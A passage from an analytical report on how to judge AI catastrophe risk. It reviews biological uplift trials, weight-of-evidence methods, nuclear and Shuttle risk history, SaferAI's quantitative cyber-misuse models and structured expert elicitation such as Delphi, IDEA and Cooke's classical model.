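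The two sources agree on DNA assembly. UK AISI found that models could retrieve the right sequences from databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order into a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. AI users in the trial struggled with the same kind of work because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Completing this task was the only one of 22 steps on which the AI group did not do better.

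The evidence on how much AI helps people with laboratory work is somewhat mixed. The institute says that in its internal studies, novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and no success rate for people without AI. In the trial, some AI users also succeeded at the core tasks, but a slightly larger share of the internet group did. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used AI and whether they grew cells. The pattern in the institute's studies might reflect motivation, since keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder. Seeing the institute's figures would help outsiders judge its claim.

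### Weighing the evidence

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in the food chain, often has to combine animal experiments, laboratory studies and data on human populations when it judges a chemical. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) sets out its procedure. Assessors first group similar evidence into "lines", then weigh each line and combine them all into a conclusion.

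Assessors first need a precise question, such as how far access to a leading model raises a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous virus, compared with using the internet alone. "Is AI a biological threat?" is too vague.

Weighing a line of evidence means judging its reliability and its relevance separately. Reliability is how far the information is correct, and relevance is how much it would help to answer the question if it were completely correct. A test score, for example, can be very reliable but only loosely relevant. The table gives one plausible weighing for the question about beginners.

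| Line of evidence | Reliability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Fairly high: many repeats, though AI often grades the answers | Low to medium: no beginner and no laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | Medium: depends on the team's skill and time | Low: shows that attackers can get answers, but not that the answers work |
| UK AISI's protocol-writing study | Medium: a clear effect, but few published details | Medium: written plans only |
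| The trial by Hong and colleagues | Medium: a strong design, but few successes | High: beginners in a laboratory, though with older models |
| Incident reports | Low to medium: only the cases companies detect and disclose | Low for uplift, higher for whether people try |
| Intelligence | Varies, and outsiders can't check it | Little for uplift, but essential for overall risk |
| Past attacks | Medium: few cases, and failed plots may be unknown | Low: they predate modern AI |

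Hardy and colleagues distinguish evidence that can answer a question by itself from evidence that helps only in combination. An uplift trial can answer the question about beginners by itself, at least roughly. An assessor judging the overall risk of an attack has to combine uplift with evidence on who might attempt one, just as EFSA combines a chemical's toxicity with how much of it people eat. Step-by-step risk models combine such evidence numerically.

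Lines of evidence may still seem to conflict after assessors have weighed them. Hardy and colleagues warn against simply dismissing the evidence that doesn't fit, because the conflict may mean that the question has more than one answer and should be split up. This is true of biological risk, where AI seems to help beginners a great deal with writing a plan and rather less with carrying it out.

EFSA wants the conclusion to state the range of possible answers and, where possible, how probable each is. For beginners using mid-2025 models, the evidence suggests that the uplift on a single laboratory task is probably modest. A doubling is possible, and a tripling is unlikely. The range should be wider for late-2026 models, mostly at the upper end, because they are more capable and no comparable trial of them seems to be public. The evidence gap is bigger for trained biologists, since there appears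 to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps them with such work.

Hardy and colleagues also recommend leaving out one line of evidence at a time to see how the conclusion changes. Without the laboratory trial, the remaining evidence would point to a larger uplift for beginners. The reassuring part of the judgement therefore depends heavily on one trial that was too small to be conclusive at the success rates it found.

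### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessor also has to check whether the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose she thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. She then sees two worrying test results, each four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 such models are dangerous. A test that flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones has the right four-to-one ratio. It flags 40 dangerous models and 190 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. A second test with the same flag rates, and errors unrelated to those of the first, flags 32 of the 40 and 38 of the 190. This raises the chance to 32 in 70, or about 46%. The odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 19 before testing, 4 to 19 after one flag and 16 to 19 after two.

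If the second test only repeats the first, perhaps because it uses the same questions, it flags the same 230 models and the chance stays at 17%. An assessor who mistakes the repeat for new evidence will believe the danger is more than twice as likely as it is. If the tests partly overlap, the chance falls in between. It is about 30% if the second result only doubles the odds once she knows the first.

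Shared benchmarks are a likely source of this mistake. Bengio and colleagues publish a chart, built from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents, that compares AI systems with experts on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. An official who reads both the documents and the chart sees some of the same scores twice. Separate benchmarks can also share a flaw. If they all use expert-written questions, they may all overstate how much a model can help a beginner, and adding another benchmark of the same kind won't fix that.

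Company data can also create false agreement. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. The companies use similar kinds of tests, so these decisions should not be counted as three separate confirmations of danger. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precaution, and Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out, so neither statement was a finding that the model was dangerous.

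The laboratory trial is more independent, though it has some links to the same sources. Hong and colleagues chose the models by their scores on public benchmarks, so a flaw in a benchmark could have led them to pick the wrong models, but it could not have made participants' cells grow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who assessed the participants' samples did not know who had used AI.

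### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* attempts this kind of synthesis for all the main risks from general-purpose AI. It grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, run its secretariat.

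Outside specialists review the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The writers make no specific policy recommendations.

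Bengio and colleagues record disagreement by describing it in the text. On loss of control, for example, they write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. They mention no votes or dissenting opinions in their account of the review process, and they state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or of the chair. This approach lets a large and divided group produce a readable document, but an official can't tell from "some experts" whether a view belongs to a handful of people or half the field. A formal poll of the experts would show the split more clearly.

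The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the results of the laboratory trial, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It does mention an unfinished uplift study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that was probably the same trial. The edition described the evidence then available for real-world uplift as mixed. One recent study had found that AI helped substantially with tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier and mostly small studies had found little or no effect.

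### Can a demand for evidence become an excuse for delay?

Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is the choice between acting too early, on weak evidence, and waiting too long for proof. Opponents of a rule can delay it by asking for one more study, and by the time the study is finished the models will have changed. Hong and colleagues completed their experiments in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial was still running. For biological weapons, the most direct proof would be someone using AI to make one. No researcher can safely or legally provide that, so a government that insists on it may get it only after an attack.

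Acting on weak evidence can also lead to serious mistakes. Many of the abilities that could help someone make a weapon also help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, so broad restrictions could slow medical research. Informed opinion can also be badly wrong. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high. The researchers had also expected beginners to find it hard to grow cells, but more than half managed it without AI. A policy that relied on this difficulty to stop beginners would have given little protection.

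These mistakes are a strong argument against burdensome measures that are hard to reverse, but a much weaker one against measures that impose little burden. Extra filters on biology questions inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but a developer can relax them when better evidence arrives. Banning a whole class of biological models would require much stronger evidence. Political decision-makers should settle how much evidence each measure requires, preferably before that evidence is available.

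Panjabi gives an example of such advance agreement from his time as the White House's top biosecurity official. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. He and his team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president.

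Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI. One is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work. He thinks this should lead to wider screening by companies that make DNA and by automated laboratories. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could help provide this proof, but officials would first have to say how large a reduction counts as "substantial". Another trigger is an order for a dangerous DNA sequence that an AI system has designed. Panjabi pairs this trigger with tools for tracing such designs, but officials would probably need those tools already to notice the order.

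## How can the chance of an unprecedented disaster be calculated?

A hospital that has never lost all power can still estimate the chance that it will. Suppose the hospital knows from its maintenance records that the grid fails once every two years on average, and that each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently of each other, neither will start in one outage out of 2,500, so the hospital should expect to lose all power about once in 5,000 years.

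Probabilistic risk assessment applies this reasoning to larger systems. Analysts break an accident or attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates into an overall risk. The method is attractive for frontier AI because it relies on evidence about the steps and can be used without a record of past catastrophes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms scenario, likelihood and consequence. In the hospital example, the scenario is a grid failure followed by two generator failures, the likelihood is 1 in 5,000 a year, and the consequence is the number of patients harmed.

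Analysts diagram scenarios as event trees or fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a grid failure, and branches forward at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes. For example, a hospital loses power if the grid fails AND both generators fail, and a generator fails if its starter is broken OR its fuel is dirty. Analysts multiply the probabilities of causes joined by AND. They add the probabilities of causes joined by OR, which is approximately correct when those probabilities are small.

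Drawing the fault tree can change the estimate by revealing that failures share a cause. Suppose that each generator's 2% failure rate consists of 1.5% for broken starters and 0.5% for dirty fuel, and that both generators draw on the same tank. Dirty fuel would then stop both at once, and the expected time between blackouts would fall from 5,000 years to about 380. Each generator is as reliable as before, but the first calculation wrongly assumed that their failures were independent.

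### The reactor study of 1975

American nuclear regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which meant they needed a probability. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay by the non-profit group SaferAI, presents this history as a model for AI.

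A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, set out to add up the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures. Nobody had done this for a reactor before. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Hanauer, a technical adviser, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. Critics attacked the comparisons, the incomplete data, errors in the calculations and the limited peer review.

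The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review Rasmussen's study. They reported their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to an NRC summary, the reviewers could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that it greatly understated its margins of error. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms, and that the study was so unclear that outsiders struggled to check it.

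Lewis nevertheless praised the method. In a broadcast interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he said his group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk. His complaint about the margins of error still matters to anyone who uses the figure. A regulator might accept a risk of 1 in 20,000 that could be wrong by a factor of five, but hesitate if the true figure could be 1 in 1,000.

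The nuclear industry's experts partly agreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, compared Lewis's findings with earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute. It argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the NRC stated in January 1979 that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

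### What the study had and had not foreseen

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators' instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

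Rasmussen's team had foreseen this general type of accident. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, above all the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the team concluded that small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed more to the risk. SaferAI's essay overstates the team's foresight when it claims that Three Mile Island unfolded through "precisely these mechanisms". The team had analysed two plants, neither of which shared Three Mile Island's design. Its treatment of human error mostly covered omissions, such as failing to reopen a valve after maintenance. It did not cover trained operators misreading the situation and turning down a working safeguard, as happened at Three Mile Island.

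Better use of incident reports might have filled this gap. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage.

Three Mile Island also provides a rough check on the probability. American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the chance of a core melting was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in that time was about 2.5%, compared with about 40% if it was 1 in 1,000. A single accident can't show which figure was closer, but it suggests that Lewis's complaint about the narrow margins of error was fair.

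The accident revived the method, which the NRC had just partly repudiated, and official inquiries recommended using it more widely. The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and appeared in draft in April 1989. Its analysts used expert panels where data were lacking and carried the experts' uncertainty through to the final figures. The NRC also ordered a peer review of the draft because it expected the results to shape its policy on severe accidents. These steps corrected the faults that Lewis had identified. The NRC now uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

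### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

A probability is much harder to correct when no calculation is shown for it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

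NASA had flown 24 missions safely before the accident, but this record did little to show which estimate was right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. The loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, because it was 1,000 times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

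Feynman preferred to estimate the space shuttle's risk from evidence about its parts and the record of comparable rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Special care might reduce that to 1 in 100, but NASA's managers were claiming a rate about 4,000 times lower than the historical one, without the test results to support it. AI developers and governments make a similar mistake if they treat a few years without a catastrophe as proof that the risk is tiny.

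### An invented attack model

Consider a made-up type of cyberattack, with four factors that multiply to give the expected damage.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $5m | $5m |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 18 |
| Expected damage per year | $20m | $90m |

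The damage rises four and a half times, even though none of the factors more than doubles. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would miss more than half of this increase.

Suppose each of the four figures with AI could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the true damage could be anywhere from $1.1m to $7.3bn. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors of equal size grow with the square root of their number, so four together are twice as large as one. The total is then likely to be wrong by a factor of up to about 9 (3 × 3), which gives a range from $10m to $810m.

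Analysts usually combine the uncertainties in the separate factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor at random from the range that experts consider plausible, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the spread of results shows the uncertainty in the overall estimate. The simulation doesn't test the experts' ranges, so if those are too narrow, the final range will be too narrow as well. The same happens if the analyst treats linked errors as independent.

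Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. If each successful attack actually causes $15m in damage rather than $5m, the totals with and without AI both triple, but the total with AI is still four and a half times the total without it.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI published a version of this method for AI in December 2025. Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas SaferAI wants to estimate the harm itself, so that regulators can set limits on it as they do elsewhere. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

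1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the categories they use would give 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past cases and statistics, and have a specialist review the figures.
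4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of hacking tasks of varying difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and then estimate again.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run the computer takes all its figures from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one factor can also be pessimistic about the others.

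To test the review in the third step, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and provides little evidence of whether review would catch subtler mistakes.

### What the nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. The most detailed scenario involves criminal gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

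They assume that without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has to get through nine steps, including entering the network (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%) and spreading to other machines (65%). The other five steps have chances between 80% and 90%. Multiplying the nine chances together gives each attack a 6.4% chance of success, or about 130 successful attacks a year across all the gangs. At about $0.8m per success, the expected damage is roughly $100m a year.

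The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates for this scenario alone, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts using copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional profiles.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the amateur invoice fraud, where AI can research victims and write convincing emails. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all contributed to the increases, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios.

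The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but the decline may also be an artefact of the ranges in those responses. Murray and colleagues found that these ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Such ranges lower the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses.

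In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were much more conservative. The human experts therefore expected a far larger increase in total damage, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If the same difference applies to the other eight scenarios, their results could be much too low.

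Even the simulated experts' results cover a wide range. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, their most likely figure for yearly damage with the AI of late 2025 was about $103m, with a 90% range from $9m to $1.7bn. With a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it was $196m, with a range from $30m to $2.9bn. The human experts' answers varied more, so these ranges are probably too narrow. The researchers advise against using their figures directly for decisions, and SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents.

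A group at the research organisation GovAI has used a similar method for a threat closer to catastrophe, a computer worm that spreads by itself and destroys data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* separates the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. In a 2025 pilot survey, experts and forecasters were asked to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10bn or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The probability of a loss above a set size is more useful to a government worried about disasters than an average yearly loss, because an average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. The $90m average in the invented model could come from 18 attacks that cost $5m each, or from a 1-in-1,000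 chance of a $90bn attack.

### Objections

A model contains only the scenarios that its builders chose to include. SaferAI's selection of scenarios favours types of attack that have happened before, and Murray and colleagues accept that it may miss new ones, such as AI agents that spread worms through self-driving cars. Analysts can add a "leak" term to a fault tree to represent causes they have left out, but SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity. A low total estimate is therefore weak reassurance, because it excludes unlisted scenarios, and some dangers are hard to imagine in advance.

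Linked factors cause the same problem as the hospital's shared fuel tank. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, crime becomes more profitable and more people will attempt it. SaferAI's models don't calculate this effect, although the experts may allow for it informally when they estimate the number of attackers. If the higher success rate in the invented model attracts another 75 attackers, the expected damage rises from $90m to $135m.

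Attackers also choose their methods, which makes attacks very different from nuclear accidents. Suppose that half of the attempts in the invented model use a method that works 6% of the time, and the other half use one that works 2% of the time, for an average success rate of 4%. A company then blocks the better method. If attackers kept trying the blocked method as often as before, the average would fall to 1% and the damage to $22.5m. In reality, many would switch to the other method. If they all did, the average would be 2% and the damage $45m. A model that ignores this switching would therefore overstate the benefit of the defence.

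Defenders adapt too, and may install better protection or use the same AI to find their own weaknesses. A risk model with fixed defences can therefore overestimate the harm. Murray and colleagues left such responses out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That assumption may be right for a small electricity company but wrong for a large bank.

A commenter on SaferAI's essay argued that such effects matter more than careful estimates of individual steps. He thought assessors would get a better answer by describing the AI to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do, because the experts could then use everything they know. He added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the model's structure, and the calculation hides this.

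SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts given a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It cited some older research that supports breaking questions down, but conceded that the findings may not apply to its models. It said it would like to use both approaches and compare them, which seems the best course. If the step-by-step total is $90m and the same experts' direct estimates centre on $900m, either the model has left out something important or the experts have misjudged the total, and the assessor should find out which before giving a minister either number.

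False precision is the easiest fault to avoid. An estimate of "$90m" implies knowledge that nobody has, so "probably between $10m and $800m" is more honest, though less impressive. Even a range can mislead if readers assume it accounts for the missing scenarios and the links between factors.

### What a wrong model is good for

The main reply to these objections is that a model can be useful even when its total is badly wrong. In the invented example, returning the success rate to 2% halves the damage from $90m to $45m, while returning either the number of attackers or the number of attempts to its old level reduces it only to $60m. Reducing the success rate is therefore the most valuable of the three changes, whether a successful attack costs $500,000 or $50m. WASH-1400 was similarly useful because its warning about small leaks and human error did not depend on whether the chance of a core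 melting was exactly 1 in 20,000.

A ranking of attack steps can also change with small changes in the estimates. SaferAI reports that, without AI, ransomware gangs found it harder to gain administrator rights than to spread through the network, and that the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. But its best guesses for the chance of success without AI were 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading, so spreading was already the harder step. The reported order probably comes from the much wider range around the first figure, which went as low as 25%. Defenders should check whether a ranking holds under small changes in the estimates before they use it to decide, for example, whether to spend more on dividing up their networks.

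Breaking the problem into steps also shows where experts disagree. SaferAI's nine experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage than about the chance of success at each step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other figures have no upper limit. But the difference also suggests that assessors trying to narrow the range of estimates for cyberattacks may learn more from police records, insurance claims and intelligence on criminal gangs than from another hacking benchmark.

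## How far can experts' probability judgements be trusted?

SaferAI's cyber models, like the reactor studies before them, rely on experts to estimate numbers that can't be taken from past records. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first figure they hear and, in meetings, defer to more senior colleagues. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements to reduce these biases.

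### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. A facilitator gives all the experts the same briefing and the same question.
2. Each expert answers alone and explains the answer in writing.
3. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, including the reasons behind the unusual ones.
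4. The experts revise their answers, again alone. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation. But the experts can still see what the majority thinks and move towards it without learning anything, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the answer is right. A three-round study also takes three or four months.

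SaferAI used a modified version of Delphi called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), as Murray and colleagues explain. Experts first investigate the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion does not have to produce agreement and is mainly useful for catching misunderstandings. If one expert thinks a "successful" ransomware attack is one that locks the files and another thinks it is one where the victim pays, they will give different probabilities even if they agree on how likely each outcome is. After the discussion, each expert makes a second, private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, usually by taking the mean.

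Delphi and IDEA normally give all experts an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a "classical model" that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. The analyst asks the experts roughly ten or more of these "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low figure (with a 5% chance that the truth is below it), a middle figure (50%) and a high figure (95%).

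The analyst then calculates two scores. The calibration score measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should lie below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst computes 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions and s and p are the actual and expected shares of answers in each of the four bands, and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

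The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products to give weights that add up to 100%.

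Suppose three invented experts answer ten seed questions, and their misses fall evenly on the high and low sides.

| Expert | True answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Under 1% |
| Carla | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 17% |

Ben's ranges are the narrowest, but the true value falls outside them so often that he has almost no influence, and a cut-off of 5% would exclude him entirely. Carla's ranges always contain the true value, but they are too wide to be very informative.

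Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions probably works better than weighting them equally. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies that Abigail Colson and Cooke checked in 2017, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration was a little worse than with equal weights. An earlier check by Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

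An analyst who used seed questions to test experts on AI catastrophe would have no past catastrophes to ask about. She would have to ask about related subjects, such as benchmark scores or recorded cybercrime, and assume that experts who answer those questions well also judge the probability of catastrophe well.

### The 272-expert study

The largest recent exercise of this kind is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, along with other experts' anonymous comments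 and AI-written summaries of them.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The two highest figures were 21.5% for AI with "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and hacking, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

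These numbers are startling, but the way the experts were recruited is one of several reasons not to take them at face value. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. About a hundred more respondents came through a public self-nomination form or targeted outreach. Participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and 34 rated environmental harm. People often study a danger because it worries them. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

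The threshold for "catastrophic" also groups together harms of very different severity. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10bn after a pilot because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. Hurricane Katrina did over $100bn of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack with the same toll would count as catastrophic, as would a pandemic that killed 50 million, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass deaths.

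The answer format may have pushed the figures up too. People who have to divide points among several boxes tend to put something in each, and an expert who had no idea and split the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%. The experts' averages differed between risks, so this doesn't prove that they were guessing, but it might help explain why even the least worrying risks got at least 5% with safeguards in place.

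It would also be wrong to add the risks up. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, whereas 18 risks that always occurred together would give 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and several of their categories overlap. For example, the risk of an AI helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

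The researchers warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They call the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The ranking is also uncertain near the top, where the margins of error overlap heavily. The study does show that many people who work on AI risk don't regard very large harm by 2030 as a remote possibility. An assessor can use that as a reason to investigate further, but not as an estimate of how often the harm will happen.

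### Three experts, three possible answers

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. The 21.5% figure is a mean, so a minority of very worried experts can raise it a lot.

The choice of average can change the result considerably. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7% and the median, or middle answer, is 1%. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.3%. The experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives about 1 to 396,000, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 73, or a probability of 1.3%.

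Suppose that a safeguard costs $30bn and would prevent a disaster costing $1tn. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 3%. A minister given the mean of the experts' estimates should therefore buy it, while a minister given the median or geometric mean of the same estimates should not.

The rules also react differently when a single expert changes her mind.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
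|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.3% |

Suppose one of three experts gives a much lower probability of catastrophe than the other two. If she lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than three-quarters. The median stays the same, which is useful if her judgement is unsound but a flaw if she is the only one who understands the problem.

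No averaging rule is correct in every case. The mean makes sense if one expert has the right figure and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all three are estimating the same figure, with errors that are as likely to divide the odds by ten as to multiply them by ten. With answers this far apart, I would not trust any single average, and a minister shouldn't either. The assessor should choose the rule before seeing the answers and publish the individual answers next to the result.

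### Specialists against superforecasters

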